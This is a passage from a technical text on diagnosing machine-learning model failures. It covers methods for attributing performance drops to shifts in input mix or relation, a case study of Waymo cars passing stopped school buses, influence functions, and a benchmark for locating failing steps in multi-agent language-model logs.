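The control is necessary because all 200 pictures were failures, and almost any change will turn a few wrong answers into right ones. Tilting the pictures the wrong way "repaired" 15, so the 35 repaired by correcting the brightness are weaker evidence than they seem. Correcting the angle repaired 120, which is much stronger evidence. The engineer should also apply the corrections to pictures that the recogniser read correctly, to check for new errors, and confirm the result with a properly mounted camera. Software can't recover detail that the tinted glass removed.

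To check whether use outside the domain caused a failure, the engineer tests the component on the closest case inside the domain. If the recogniser misreads a French sign in France, the engineer tests it on a German sign with the same meaning, at the same distance and in the same light. A correct reading suggests that the location caused the failure, while another misreading suggests that something else was wrong as well.

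Replaying a recording can't show how drivers would have responded to a different route, or what a website would have returned if a software agent had sent a different request. To test these reactions, the engineer needs a simulator that responds to the component's output, or a small randomised trial in live use where that is safe. The simulator has to reproduce the reactions correctly. One that simulated each robotaxi separately would have missed the queue in San Francisco.

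Restoring one element at a time can also miss causes that work together. In the bus example, the two corrections repaired 35 and 120 pictures separately but 190 together, 35 more than the sum. Those extra pictures needed both corrections, so their failures can't be attributed to the tinted glass or the tilted camera alone.

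## Dividing a drop in performance among several causes

Some of the bus company's pictures stayed unreadable until an engineer corrected both the brightness and the angle. Similarly, when average performance falls after two things change at once, part of the loss may come from their combination, and the engineer needs a rule for dividing that part between the two changes.

Suppose a model recognises spoken commands. At first, 80 per cent of the commands come from indoors, but later only 50 per cent do. Accuracy indoors stays at 95 per cent, while accuracy outdoors falls from 80 to 70 per cent. Overall accuracy falls from 92 to 82.5 per cent, a drop of 9.5 points:

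$$0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 80 = 92.0 \qquad 0.5 \times 95 + 0.5 \times 70 = 82.5$$

The mix of inputs has changed, and the relation between outdoor inputs and correct outputs appears to have changed too. To measure each effect, the engineer changes one at a time in the calculation. Changing the mix first, while keeping the old accuracies, gives 87.5 per cent, so the mix accounts for 4.5 points of the drop and the changed relation for the remaining 5.0. If the engineer instead starts with the new accuracies and keeps the old mix, the result is 90 per cent, so the relation accounts for 2.0 points and the mix for 7.5.

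| | Mix changed first | Relation changed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost to the mix | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Points lost to the relation | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The two orders give different results because a drop in outdoor accuracy lowers overall accuracy more when more commands come from outdoors. The new mix alone lowers accuracy by 4.5 points, and the changed relation alone lowers it by 2.0. The other 3.0 points appear only when both have changed, so they count toward whichever change comes second. Averaging the two orders splits them equally. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members.

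The figure of 6.0 is the average loss from the change in mix, with both orders weighted equally by convention. Sometimes a different convention is better. If the mix changed in March and outdoor accuracy fell in June, the dashboard showed a loss of 4.5 points and then another of 5.0, and those figures describe the history more accurately than the average does.

The average also doesn't show why performance fell. The change in mix lowered accuracy only because the model was 15 points worse outdoors from the beginning, which could be due to a coverage gap or a design limit. The later fall outdoors could be concept drift, but a faulty microphone driver might produce the same numbers. The calculation also leaves out the 8 per cent of commands that the model already got wrong before the drop, because it divides only the change.

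### Using the inputs that both periods share

An engineer can do this arithmetic by hand for two groups, but with dozens of inputs, hardly any two cases are alike, and some new cases may resemble nothing in the old data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) deals with this by comparing the old and new relations between inputs and outcomes only on inputs that are reasonably common in both periods.

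Let $R_{old}(x)$ and $R_{new}(x)$ be the model's average loss on input $x$ under the old and new relations. If $p_{old}$ and $p_{new}$ are the densities of the inputs in the two periods, the shared distribution $S$ has a density proportional to

$$\frac{p_{old}(x)\,p_{new}(x)}{p_{old}(x)+p_{new}(x)}$$

which is small wherever either of them is small. The increase in loss then has three parts:

$$\left(E_S[R_{old}] - E_{old}[R_{old}]\right) + E_S[R_{new} - R_{old}] + \left(E_{new}[R_{new}] - E_S[R_{new}]\right)$$

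The first part of the drop comes from moving from the old mix of inputs to the shared one, the second from the change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, and the third from moving from the shared mix to the new one. Inputs that were rare or absent in the old data contribute mainly to the third part.

To estimate the parts from two samples of equal size, the engineer follows four steps:

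1. Calculate the average loss on labelled cases from each period.
2. Train a classifier to guess from the inputs alone whether a case is old or new.
3. Weight each old case by its estimated probability of being new, and each new case by its estimated probability of being old.
4. Calculate the weighted average losses and take the differences.

In the speech example, the classifier would give an outdoor command a 71 per cent chance of being new and an indoor one a 38 per cent chance. After weighting, outdoor commands make up about 32 per cent of the shared mix. The change in the relation therefore accounts for 32 per cent of the 10-point fall, or 3.2 points, and the change in the mix accounts for the other 6.3.

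In this example, every way of dividing the drop amounts to a choice of the mix on which to measure the changed relation.

| Mix used to measure the changed relation | Outdoor share | Points lost to the mix | Points lost to the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Shared | 32% | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Midpoint (Shapley) | 35% | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| New | 50% | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The method needs labelled cases from both periods, but only enough from the later period to evaluate a model, not to train one. It also needs a performance measure that is an average of per-case losses, which rules out the F1 score.

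Cai and colleagues tested it on models that use American census records to predict whether a person has a job. They created the cause of each drop themselves. In the first test, they trained a model on data from West Virginia without information on education and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. In the other two tests, they trained models on data with too many young people and applied them to the general population. The table gives the three parts of each drop in percentage points.

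| Created cause | Old to shared mix | Relation | Shared to new mix | Repair | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education missing from the inputs | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61%, 70% |
| Nobody over 25 in training | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Train on more people of all ages | 66%, 73% |
| Too few people over 25 in training | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the existing data | 69%, 80% |

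In each test, the largest part matched the cause that had been created, and no standard error exceeded about 1.3 points. The parts indicated the right repair less reliably. Cai and colleagues suggest collecting new data when the third part is large and reweighting existing data when the first is. In the last test, the third part was larger than the first, yet reweighting worked well. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two mix parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

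An experiment with satellite images shows how much the division depends on the way the model represents its inputs. Cai and colleagues compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to make its internal features for old and new images hard to tell apart. Both lost about 7 points on newer images. Using each network's own features as the inputs, the researchers attributed all of the ordinary classifier's loss to a change in the mix of inputs, but 5.3 points of the second classifier's loss to a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The second training method had removed most of the difference between the features of old and new images without making the classifier any better on the new ones. Because both models faced the same change in the world, the share assigned to each cause partly reflects the model and its inputs.

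### Shapley shares for causal mechanisms

Dividing a drop between mix and relation is often too coarse. A hospital may want to know whether its patients are older, sicker at a given age, or treated differently. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides the drop among causal mechanisms. Each mechanism is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes, such as blood pressure given age. Someone who knows the field draws a causal graph to show which variables directly affect which.

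The engineer imagines replacing the old mechanisms with the new ones in every possible order. If $C$ is the set of $n$ mechanisms, and $V(S)$ is the change in performance when only those in $S$ take their new form, the share of mechanism $d$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{d\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[V(S \cup \{d\}) - V(S)\right]$$

For the mix in the speech example, this is half of [(4.5 − 0) + (9.5 − 2.0)], or 6.0 again. Six mechanisms require 64 combinations and twenty require more than a million, so Zhang and colleagues use approximations for large graphs.

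No data exist for a mix of old and new conditions, such as the new age distribution with the old treatment. Importance weighting estimates the model's performance under such a mix by reweighting the old cases, with a separate weight for each changed mechanism. The weights multiply, so a case with five weights of 3 counts 243 times, and errors in the weights multiply too. If the weights are exact, the mechanisms' shares add up to the total change in performance. A mechanism gets no share if it hasn't changed or if its change doesn't affect the model's performance. A change that improved performance can have a negative share.

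The method assumes that the graph is correct and includes every relevant variable, and that the old data contain all the values found in the new data. It also needs labels from both settings. The graph is necessary because different causes can change the error by the same amount. Suppose a model predicts $Y$ as $\phi X$. If $Y$ causes $X$ and the average of $Y$ rises from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$, the squared error changes by $(1-\phi)^2(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)$. The error changes by the same amount if $X$ causes $Y$ and the average of $X$ rises from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$. An engineer therefore can't tell from the size of the drop whether a change in $Y$ or in $X$ caused it.

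In their main case study, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care using records from four hospitals in the US Midwest, then tested it on only 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. They skewed the training data young by making patients under 63 five times as likely to be included as older ones. The model's Brier score was worse by 0.0366 in the South, and their method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5 per cent, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data removed 36.6 per cent of the drop in performance.

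This confirms that age mattered, but not the figure of 29.5 per cent, because nobody knew the correct share and the regions differed in other ways.

Errors in the weights are a practical weakness of the method. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) reduces their effect by combining weighting with regression. The regression step estimates accuracy under the new mix and the old relation by averaging the old accuracies over the new mix, which gives 87.5 per cent in the speech example. If the regression wrongly put the old outdoor accuracy at 90 per cent, the result would be 92.5. The combined method then reweights the regression's errors on the old cases to the new mix. The regression is 10 points too high on outdoor commands, which make up half of the new mix, so the correction is −5 and the answer is again 87.5.

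If the regression is right but the weights are wrong, the correction averages to zero and the answer is still correct. The answer is also correct if only the weights are right. With several mechanisms, either the regression or the weights must be right for each one. The engineer needs to know only a causal order of the variables, not the full graph, but still has to assume that no important variable is missing.

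### Finding the subgroup first

An average can hide a large problem in one subgroup, as with the rainy-night signs. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT, which first tests whether any subgroup above a minimum size has lost more performance than a set tolerance. It tests separately for changes in the mix and in the relation. The engineer chooses the minimum size and the tolerance in advance. SHIFT uses half of the data to find a suspicious subgroup and the other half to test it, so that a chance pattern isn't tested on the same data that produced it.

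If the test finds such a subgroup, SHIFT looks for a small set of variables that could explain the loss. It tests whether a change in each set alone would explain the loss in every subgroup, within the tolerance. It rejects sets that leave too much unexplained and flags the rest. The engineer needs labelled data from both settings, but no causal graph.

The test works like a process of elimination, so a flagged variable is only one that the data haven't ruled out. With little data, the test may rule out few variables, leaving poor explanations alongside good ones. Singh and colleagues leave it to a human expert to decide which flagged variable is the real cause.

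The researchers applied SHIFT to a model that predicts unexpected returns to hospital. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1 points when it moved from an academic hospital to one that serves mainly poorer patients. It fell by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 41.8 per cent of the second hospital's patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits most strongly for both the mix and the relation, so the researchers suspected that this variable had a different meaning at each hospital. They found that the hospitals had extracted it from their records in different ways. After they corrected the extraction, the change in mix no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

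The fault in this case was in the data pipeline. The researchers used a statistical test to find the affected variable, but they had to inspect the extraction procedure to find out what was wrong.

SHIFT can also help limit a repair to the affected subgroup and the relevant variables. A model trained to predict public health insurance in Nebraska lost 13.7 points of accuracy in Louisiana. Singh and colleagues updated it only for the affected subgroup and with respect to demographic variables. This raised its AUC to 0.748, compared with 0.730 when they retrained it for everyone on all variables. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage may be due to chance.

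### Scanner or annotator

A model that outlines lesions in brain scans can score badly at a new hospital because the scanner produces different images or because the radiologists who draw the reference outlines have different habits. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) extended Shapley attribution to divide the drop in performance between such causes. The data came from 53 patients with multiple sclerosis at four centres, with outlines by seven annotators.

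In one experiment, they trained a model on one annotator's outlines and tested it on another's. In the other, they trained on data from three centres and tested on data from the fourth. They measured performance by the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. The table gives the average contribution to the drop in percentage points, with its standard deviation.

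| What the experiment changed | Share of the annotation | Share of the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| Centre | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |

In both experiments, the method attributed the larger share of the drop to the intended cause. But every standard deviation is larger than its average, so the result for any single pair of annotators or any one scan could easily point the wrong way. The method also attributed part of the drop to the mechanism that was not supposed to change. Gordaliza and colleagues think the annotators may have outlined different patients or changed their habits over time. Errors in weights estimated from so few patients could also cause this. The researchers had no correct shares to check against, and recommend tests on artificial data where these are known.

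When changes in annotation account for a large share of the drop, the model's outlines may be exactly as good as before, because the standard for judging them changed. Leest and colleagues exclude changes in how labels are recorded from their method because such changes affect only the measurement of performance. Retraining the model to imitate the new annotator would raise its score but would not necessarily benefit patients.

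### Tests against known causes

Researchers can check an attribution properly only if they created the change themselves. Zhang and colleagues did so with an artificial dataset of five variables and a correct causal graph. Their method attributed the whole change in accuracy to the mechanisms they had altered, whether they altered one or two. The alternatives did worse:

- Looking at each variable separately, without its causes, gave a large share to a variable that had changed only as a consequence of something else.
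- Connecting every variable to every other usually identified the main cause but gave noisy results.
- A heuristic based on how much the model relied on each input could not assign any share to a change in how the outcome arose.
- Measuring how far each distribution had moved gave figures that bore no useful relation to the loss of performance.

The last failure reflects a distinction that *ShapShift* (2026) draws between methods that explain a shift in the data and methods that explain its effect on a model. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the difference with coloured pictures of digits. They trained one model that relied on colour and another that largely ignored it, then changed how often each colour appeared with each label. Their method attributed the first model's entire drop in performance to this change, but almost none of the second model's.

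A harder test used artificial photographs of faces with nine attributes, such as glasses or a moustache. Zhang and colleagues altered between one and six of the mechanisms behind the attributes and checked whether the largest shares of the drop in performance went to the altered ones. The average score was 1.00 with one alteration, 0.72 with two and between 0.85 and 0.93 with three to six. High scores are easier to get with many alterations, because picking six of the nine mechanisms at random would be right about two thirds of the time. Some alterations had little effect on the model, and the method was right to give those a small share, although doing so can lower its score.

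Singh and colleagues ran simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting. When they changed the relation in one subgroup, SHIFT detected it in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 26 per cent for the better of two general-purpose tests. When they changed the mix, the figures were 94 and 46 per cent. SHIFT also flagged only the variable responsible for most of a drop, while several other methods also flagged a second variable or flagged none. The second variable had changed, but too little to matter under the tolerance they had set.

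None of these studies tests the shared-support decomposition, Shapley attribution and SHIFT on the same deliberately introduced causes. Each shows that its own method does better than simpler alternatives on data that suit its assumptions. *TRACE* (2026), which divides the change in error when a retrained model replaces an old one, does the same. Its overall diagnostic score closely tracked the true change in error on two artificial datasets, but this tests the total more than the individual shares. An engineer choosing between the methods can decide based on the information available. The shared-support decomposition needs the fewest assumptions, Shapley attribution needs a trustworthy graph, and SHIFT is the natural choice if complaints come from one kind of user.

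### Where attribution breaks down

If a kind of input never occurred in the reference data, nobody can calculate how well the model used to do on it. Suppose a tenth of the new commands come from inside moving cars, and the old data contain none. The shared-support decomposition puts these commands' contribution to the drop in its third part, which is reasonable. Methods that reweight the old data to match the new can't account for them, because there are no old examples to reweight. Very rare inputs are almost as difficult to handle. If commands from cars were 2 of 1,000 old cases and are 200 of 1,000 new ones, each of the 2 must count 100 times, so a different result on one of them would move the estimate by 10 percentage points.

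If the causal graph is wrong, a drop with one cause can be split among several. Zhang and colleagues took a case where only the relation between $X$ and $Y$ had changed and reversed the arrow between them in the graph. The mechanisms for $X$ and $Y$ then each received a share of the drop. The shares still added up to the correct total, so nothing in the output would have alerted an engineer to the mistake.

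An unmeasured variable can make one kind of cause look like another. Suppose that in the speech example accuracy outdoors was always 85 per cent in calm weather and 60 per cent in wind, and that windy recordings grew from 20 to 60 per cent of the outdoor ones. Outdoor accuracy then falls from 80 to 70 per cent, as before. Once the engineer records the wind, all 9.5 points are attributed to the mix and none to the relation. The same thing happened in the census test with missing education. The states differed partly in how many people had each level of education, but without that variable the difference appeared as a changed relation.

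Data pipeline faults cause the same confusion. After the failed join in the churn example, the share of leavers among users recorded as inactive fell from 40 to 17 per cent, so a decomposition based on the recorded values would show a changed relation between inactivity and leaving. Leest and colleagues point out that existing attribution methods don't explicitly separate changes in the population from changes in how the pipeline records it, which is another reason to rule out pipeline faults first.

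With few labels, the shares are too uncertain to rank. Suppose the speech team has labels for 200 outdoor commands from the old period and 100 from the new. The fall of 10 points has a standard error of about 5.4 points. The relation's Shapley share is 35 per cent of that fall, so it is 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.9. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 7.2 points. This assumes that the engineer knows the mix exactly.

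The uncertainty is greater when the engineer also has to estimate weights. Zhang and colleagues measured it in an artificial example with one input, where the relation's correct share of the drop was 0.169 in units of squared error. With 1,000 cases, the typical error of their preferred estimator was about 0.18, which is larger than the share. The error was about 0.12 with 10,000 cases and about 0.04 with 50,000. Many teams that need to attribute a drop have only a few hundred new labels.

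### Why the largest share need not be repaired first

A cause's share of a past drop can differ from the improvement an engineer would get by repairing it. In the speech example, the relation has a share of 3.5 points, but restoring outdoor accuracy to 80 per cent would gain 5.0. Restoring the old mix would gain 7.5, against a share of 6.0. These gains add up to 12.5 points, more than the whole drop, because each includes the 3.0 points that are lost only when both changes occur together. In the intensive-care study, age similarly had a share of 29.5 per cent, but retraining reduced the drop by 36.6 per cent.

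The cause with the larger share may also be one that nobody can undo. The speech team can't send its users back indoors, but raising the model's outdoor accuracy from 70 to 85 per cent would gain as much as restoring the old mix. The team might do this by collecting outdoor recordings or changing the model's design, though the shares don't indicate which would work.

Fixes also differ in cost and time. Cai and colleagues note that adding a variable such as education is often cheaper than collecting enough data to train a new model. If a driver update would take an afternoon and restore the 10 points lost outdoors, it makes sense to install it before starting a year of data collection, even though the mix accounts for more of the drop.

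## Tracing a single failure to its cause

Dividing an average drop among its causes doesn't show which one caused a particular failure. The sign recogniser misreads 18 per cent of speed-limit signs on rainy nights and 2 per cent in other conditions. If it would also misread 2 per cent of the rainy-night signs on a dry day, then on a dry day it would correctly read at least 16 of every 18 signs that it misreads on rainy nights. The chance that any one of those 18 misreadings was due to rain and darkness is therefore at least 89 per cent, but the engineer has to examine the recording to find out whether a particular sign is one of the 16.

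A single failure may also have a cause too rare to affect any average, such as one wrong answer from a human assistant. There may be no second incident to compare it with, so the engineer replays the first with something changed and compares the results.

### From the record to a replay

An investigation of one incident has six steps:

1. Preserve the inputs, the outputs and the exact version of every component, along with any messages from people or other systems.
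2. Put all the events in order on a single clock.
3. Replay the incident with nothing changed, to check that the failure recurs.
4. Change one factor at a time and replay it again.
5. Look for similar cases in the training data.
6. List the changes that would have prevented the outcome.

The first step is urgent because software updates and routine deletion destroy evidence. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, is a good guide to what to keep. NHTSA was investigating cars that had passed stopped school buses. It asked for the software version in each incident, any use of remote assistance, and video from at least 30 seconds before the violation until at least 30 seconds after it. It also asked for the paths the car had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users, synchronised with the video. With those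 predictions, an investigator can distinguish a car that never recognised the bus from one that recognised it but expected it to pull away, even if the two look the same on video.

In the second step, a clock error can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose a car's log shows it moving off at 8:00:10, and the assistance centre's log shows an answer going out at 8:00:12. The car seems to have moved without waiting for the answer. But if the centre's clock is three seconds fast, the answer went out at 8:00:09 and the car may have acted on it.

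A deterministic component needs only one replay to reproduce a failure, but a language-model agent needs many. If an agent fails in one run out of 200, 20 replays have only about a 10 per cent chance of reproducing the failure. Feeding the recorded outputs back in up to a chosen step and letting the agent continue from there is more efficient. If the agent fails in 1 of 20 runs continued from just before step 8, and in 14 of 20 continued from just after it, something in step 8 made the failure much more likely.

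The engineer can then narrow down the possible causes by counting similar training cases and retraining with more of them, as with the rainy-night signs.

The last step should include only changes that somebody could realistically make and that would have restored what the design, the specification or the law called for. Without this limit, the list could include changes such as closing the road, which would also have prevented a crash.

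### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side while students were getting off. NHTSA, which described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October after a media report about it. The agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

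The Austin school district in Texas had meanwhile documented 19 violations. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Waymo explained the failure in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on 10 December. Its software already had features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October while analysing an increase in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated the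 software in all 3,067 affected systems so that staying still for a school bus with active signals takes precedence over clearing the way.

If the manufacturer's explanation is right, the old rule about priority vehicles was a dormant fault that the new predictions activated. The explanation is plausible because it identifies both a mechanism and a change that should remove it, but the recall report contains no replay results. A direct test would replay the September recordings twice, once with the software from before 20 August and once with the August software and only the priority rule changed. The second replay matters because the November update also included other improvements around school buses.

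Timing alone is weak evidence that the August release caused the failures, because a new school year began at about the same time and the cars would have met more school buses even if their software had stayed the same. In its letter, NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. That figure is needed to tell whether the cars behaved worse or just met more buses.

The dates also allow for other causes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents in Atlanta since May, the latest on 11 November. If any of them happened before the August release, that release can't have caused it. The 11 November incident happened during the rollout of the update, as did the last of the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the behaviour, on 14 November. For both, an investigator would need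 to know which version the car was running.

Waymo said in early December that it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January, the Austin district's count had risen from 19 to 24, as School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of the five additional cases may have happened before the update and been discovered later, but at least one happened well after it.

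### The incident of 12 January 2026

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of that incident. At about 7:55 AM, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

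The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

The car had already stopped and moved only after the answer, so a "Yes" would probably have kept it in place. That makes the wrong answer a cause of the violation. The recall report describes a different mechanism, in which the software itself decided to clear the way. The wrong answer is an environment mismatch because the design relied on the human answering correctly.

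The failure had other causes besides the answer. If the car had recognised the signals with enough confidence, it would not have needed to ask. If its design had required stronger evidence than a single "No" before it passed a possible school bus, the mistake might have done no harm. The question may also have contributed, because a "No" can mean either that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off.

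An investigator could test some of this by showing the same video to several other agents. If most of them also answered "No", the view or the wording would be a more likely cause than one person's lapse. Showing the video with the passing cars removed would test whether their behaviour made the signals seem inactive. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't describe what the agent could see, and a September 2026 copy gives no probable cause. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) still described the NTSB investigation as under way in November.

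### Incidents after the update

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate, and opening one is not a finding that the remedy failed. According to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), by Bot Mutiny, a little-known website that read the filing, NHTSA says that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. Reuters also reported, in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), carried by Claims Journal, that most of the incidents happened after that date and that NHTSA will try to determine what caused the later ones.

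Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Further violations could still have occurred, because not every violation leads to a citation. For example, the first event that Waymo traced to the August release did not lead to one. The months since March also include the summer holidays.

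The majority also doesn't show that the update made no difference. The August release was broadly deployed about two months before the update ended, and the query came almost twelve months after it ended. If, to use invented figures, there were 30 incidents in the first period and 40 in the second, most would have happened after the update, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from 15 to 3.3. A fair comparison would use incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, and nobody has published that figure.

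Waymo had also met with the Austin school district about collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to a company statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This raises the possibility of a coverage gap in recognising bus signals. The table compares the main facts with the fault categories.

| Fact | What it suggests | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
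|---|---|---|
| Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release | A design limit; the software changed, which counts against drift | The new school year brought more encounters with buses |
| The update changed which rule takes precedence | A design limit | If the new prediction method was learned, its training data may have lacked stopped school buses |
| Waymo and the district collected data on light patterns | A coverage gap | Collecting data shows that Waymo thought the patterns worth studying, not that its training data lacked them |
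| A remote agent wrongly answered "No" on 12 January | An environment mismatch | The car may have had to ask because of a coverage gap or a design limit |
| The weather on 12 January was clear, in daylight | Against bad weather or darkness as the cause | The angle or a passing car may still have hidden the signals |
| Most of the incidents identified came after the update | Against the August change as the only cause, if the update worked | Nobody has published incident rates or causes |

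The evidence best supports a design limit as the cause of the autumn incidents that Waymo linked to the August release. It best supports an environment mismatch as the cause of the 12 January incident, although the reason for the car's uncertainty is still unknown. Treating all the violations as one failure would hide this difference. The query was still open on 20 November 2026, when The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) described two further recalls for other behaviour.

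### Tracing an output to training examples

The fifth step, a search for similar training cases, finds examples that may have caused the failure but doesn't show whether they did. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them from statistics.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that give the lowest average loss on $n$ training examples. If the engineer removed example $z_i$ and trained again, the loss on a test case $z$ would change by approximately

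$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell$ measures how the loss on one case responds to small changes in the parameters, and $H$ measures how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. A positive result means the example helped with this test case, because removing it would raise the loss, and a negative result means it hurt.

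A model with a single parameter shows how the approximation works. Suppose it predicts 30 minutes for every parcel delivery, the average of five past times (20, 22, 24, 26 and 58 minutes). Removing the 58 would lower the prediction by an estimated 28/5 minutes, to 24.4. This influence estimate is close to the true average without the 58, which is 23. The relative error in the estimated change is $1/n$ for $n$ examples, so it is 20 per cent here and would be 0.1 per cent with 1,000 examples.

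Influence functions are harder to apply to deep networks, because training rarely ends at a single lowest point and $H$ is far too large to calculate exactly. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation. In a neural network, the estimates correspond poorly to retraining from the beginning without an example. They correspond better to adjusting the finished model slightly to reduce that example's effect while keeping the model's parameters and other predictions close to what they were. The estimates are therefore a poor guide for an investigator who wants to know what would have happened without the example.

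The true effect of a single training example is hard to measure. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can alter many of a model's answers. Removing one example from a million will usually have a smaller effect. Researchers therefore often test attribution methods on groups of examples. They train many copies of a model on random subsets of the data, predict each copy's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset, and check how well the predictions correlate with the actual outputs.

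Results for language models are mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests, partly because a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates more exactly how the result of a complete training run depends on each example. It reported nearly optimal predictions of the effect of removing some data. The method requires the original data and training code, and a company that licenses a model will seldom have either.

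A training example can also influence a model's answer without stating the fact the answer depends on. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) traced an 8-billion-parameter model's outputs to its training text. Its influence method was better than an ordinary keyword search at finding passages that affected the model's answer, though the keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. If an agent gives an outdated tax threshold, a keyword search may find the old rule in the training text, but that doesn't prove the model got its answer from there.

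Attribution is most useful for finding harmful examples in the training set, such as mislabelled pictures. It can't reveal a coverage gap directly, because missing examples have no scores. If the recogniser mistakes a toad sign for a deer sign, the highest-scoring examples may all be ordinary deer signs with correct labels. This would hint at a coverage gap, but the engineer would still have to add toad signs and retrain. To check whether a group of examples is harmful, the engineer can retrain without the 100 highest-scoring suspects and, as a control, without 100 random examples, using several seeds for each.

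### Which agent failed, and at which step

When a language-model agent fails, the mistake is often in its instructions, tools or earlier steps, so its log is usually a better place to start than its training data. In a multi-agent system, where agents with different roles pass work to one another, the log may contain dozens of steps.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the mistake in such logs. It introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Some of the systems came from an algorithm that assembles a team of agents for each task, and others from a hand-designed system. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure, the decisive step and the reason.

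The benchmark defines the decisive step by a counterfactual. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that results from replacing agent $i$'s action at step $t$ with a correct one. The step is a decisive error if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the answer.

The researchers compared three ways of using a language model to trace a failure. The model could read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time and stop at the first decisive error, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent responsible, but only 14.2 per cent for identifying the step where the error occurred. Reading the whole log worked better for finding the agent, while reading step by step worked better for finding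 the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

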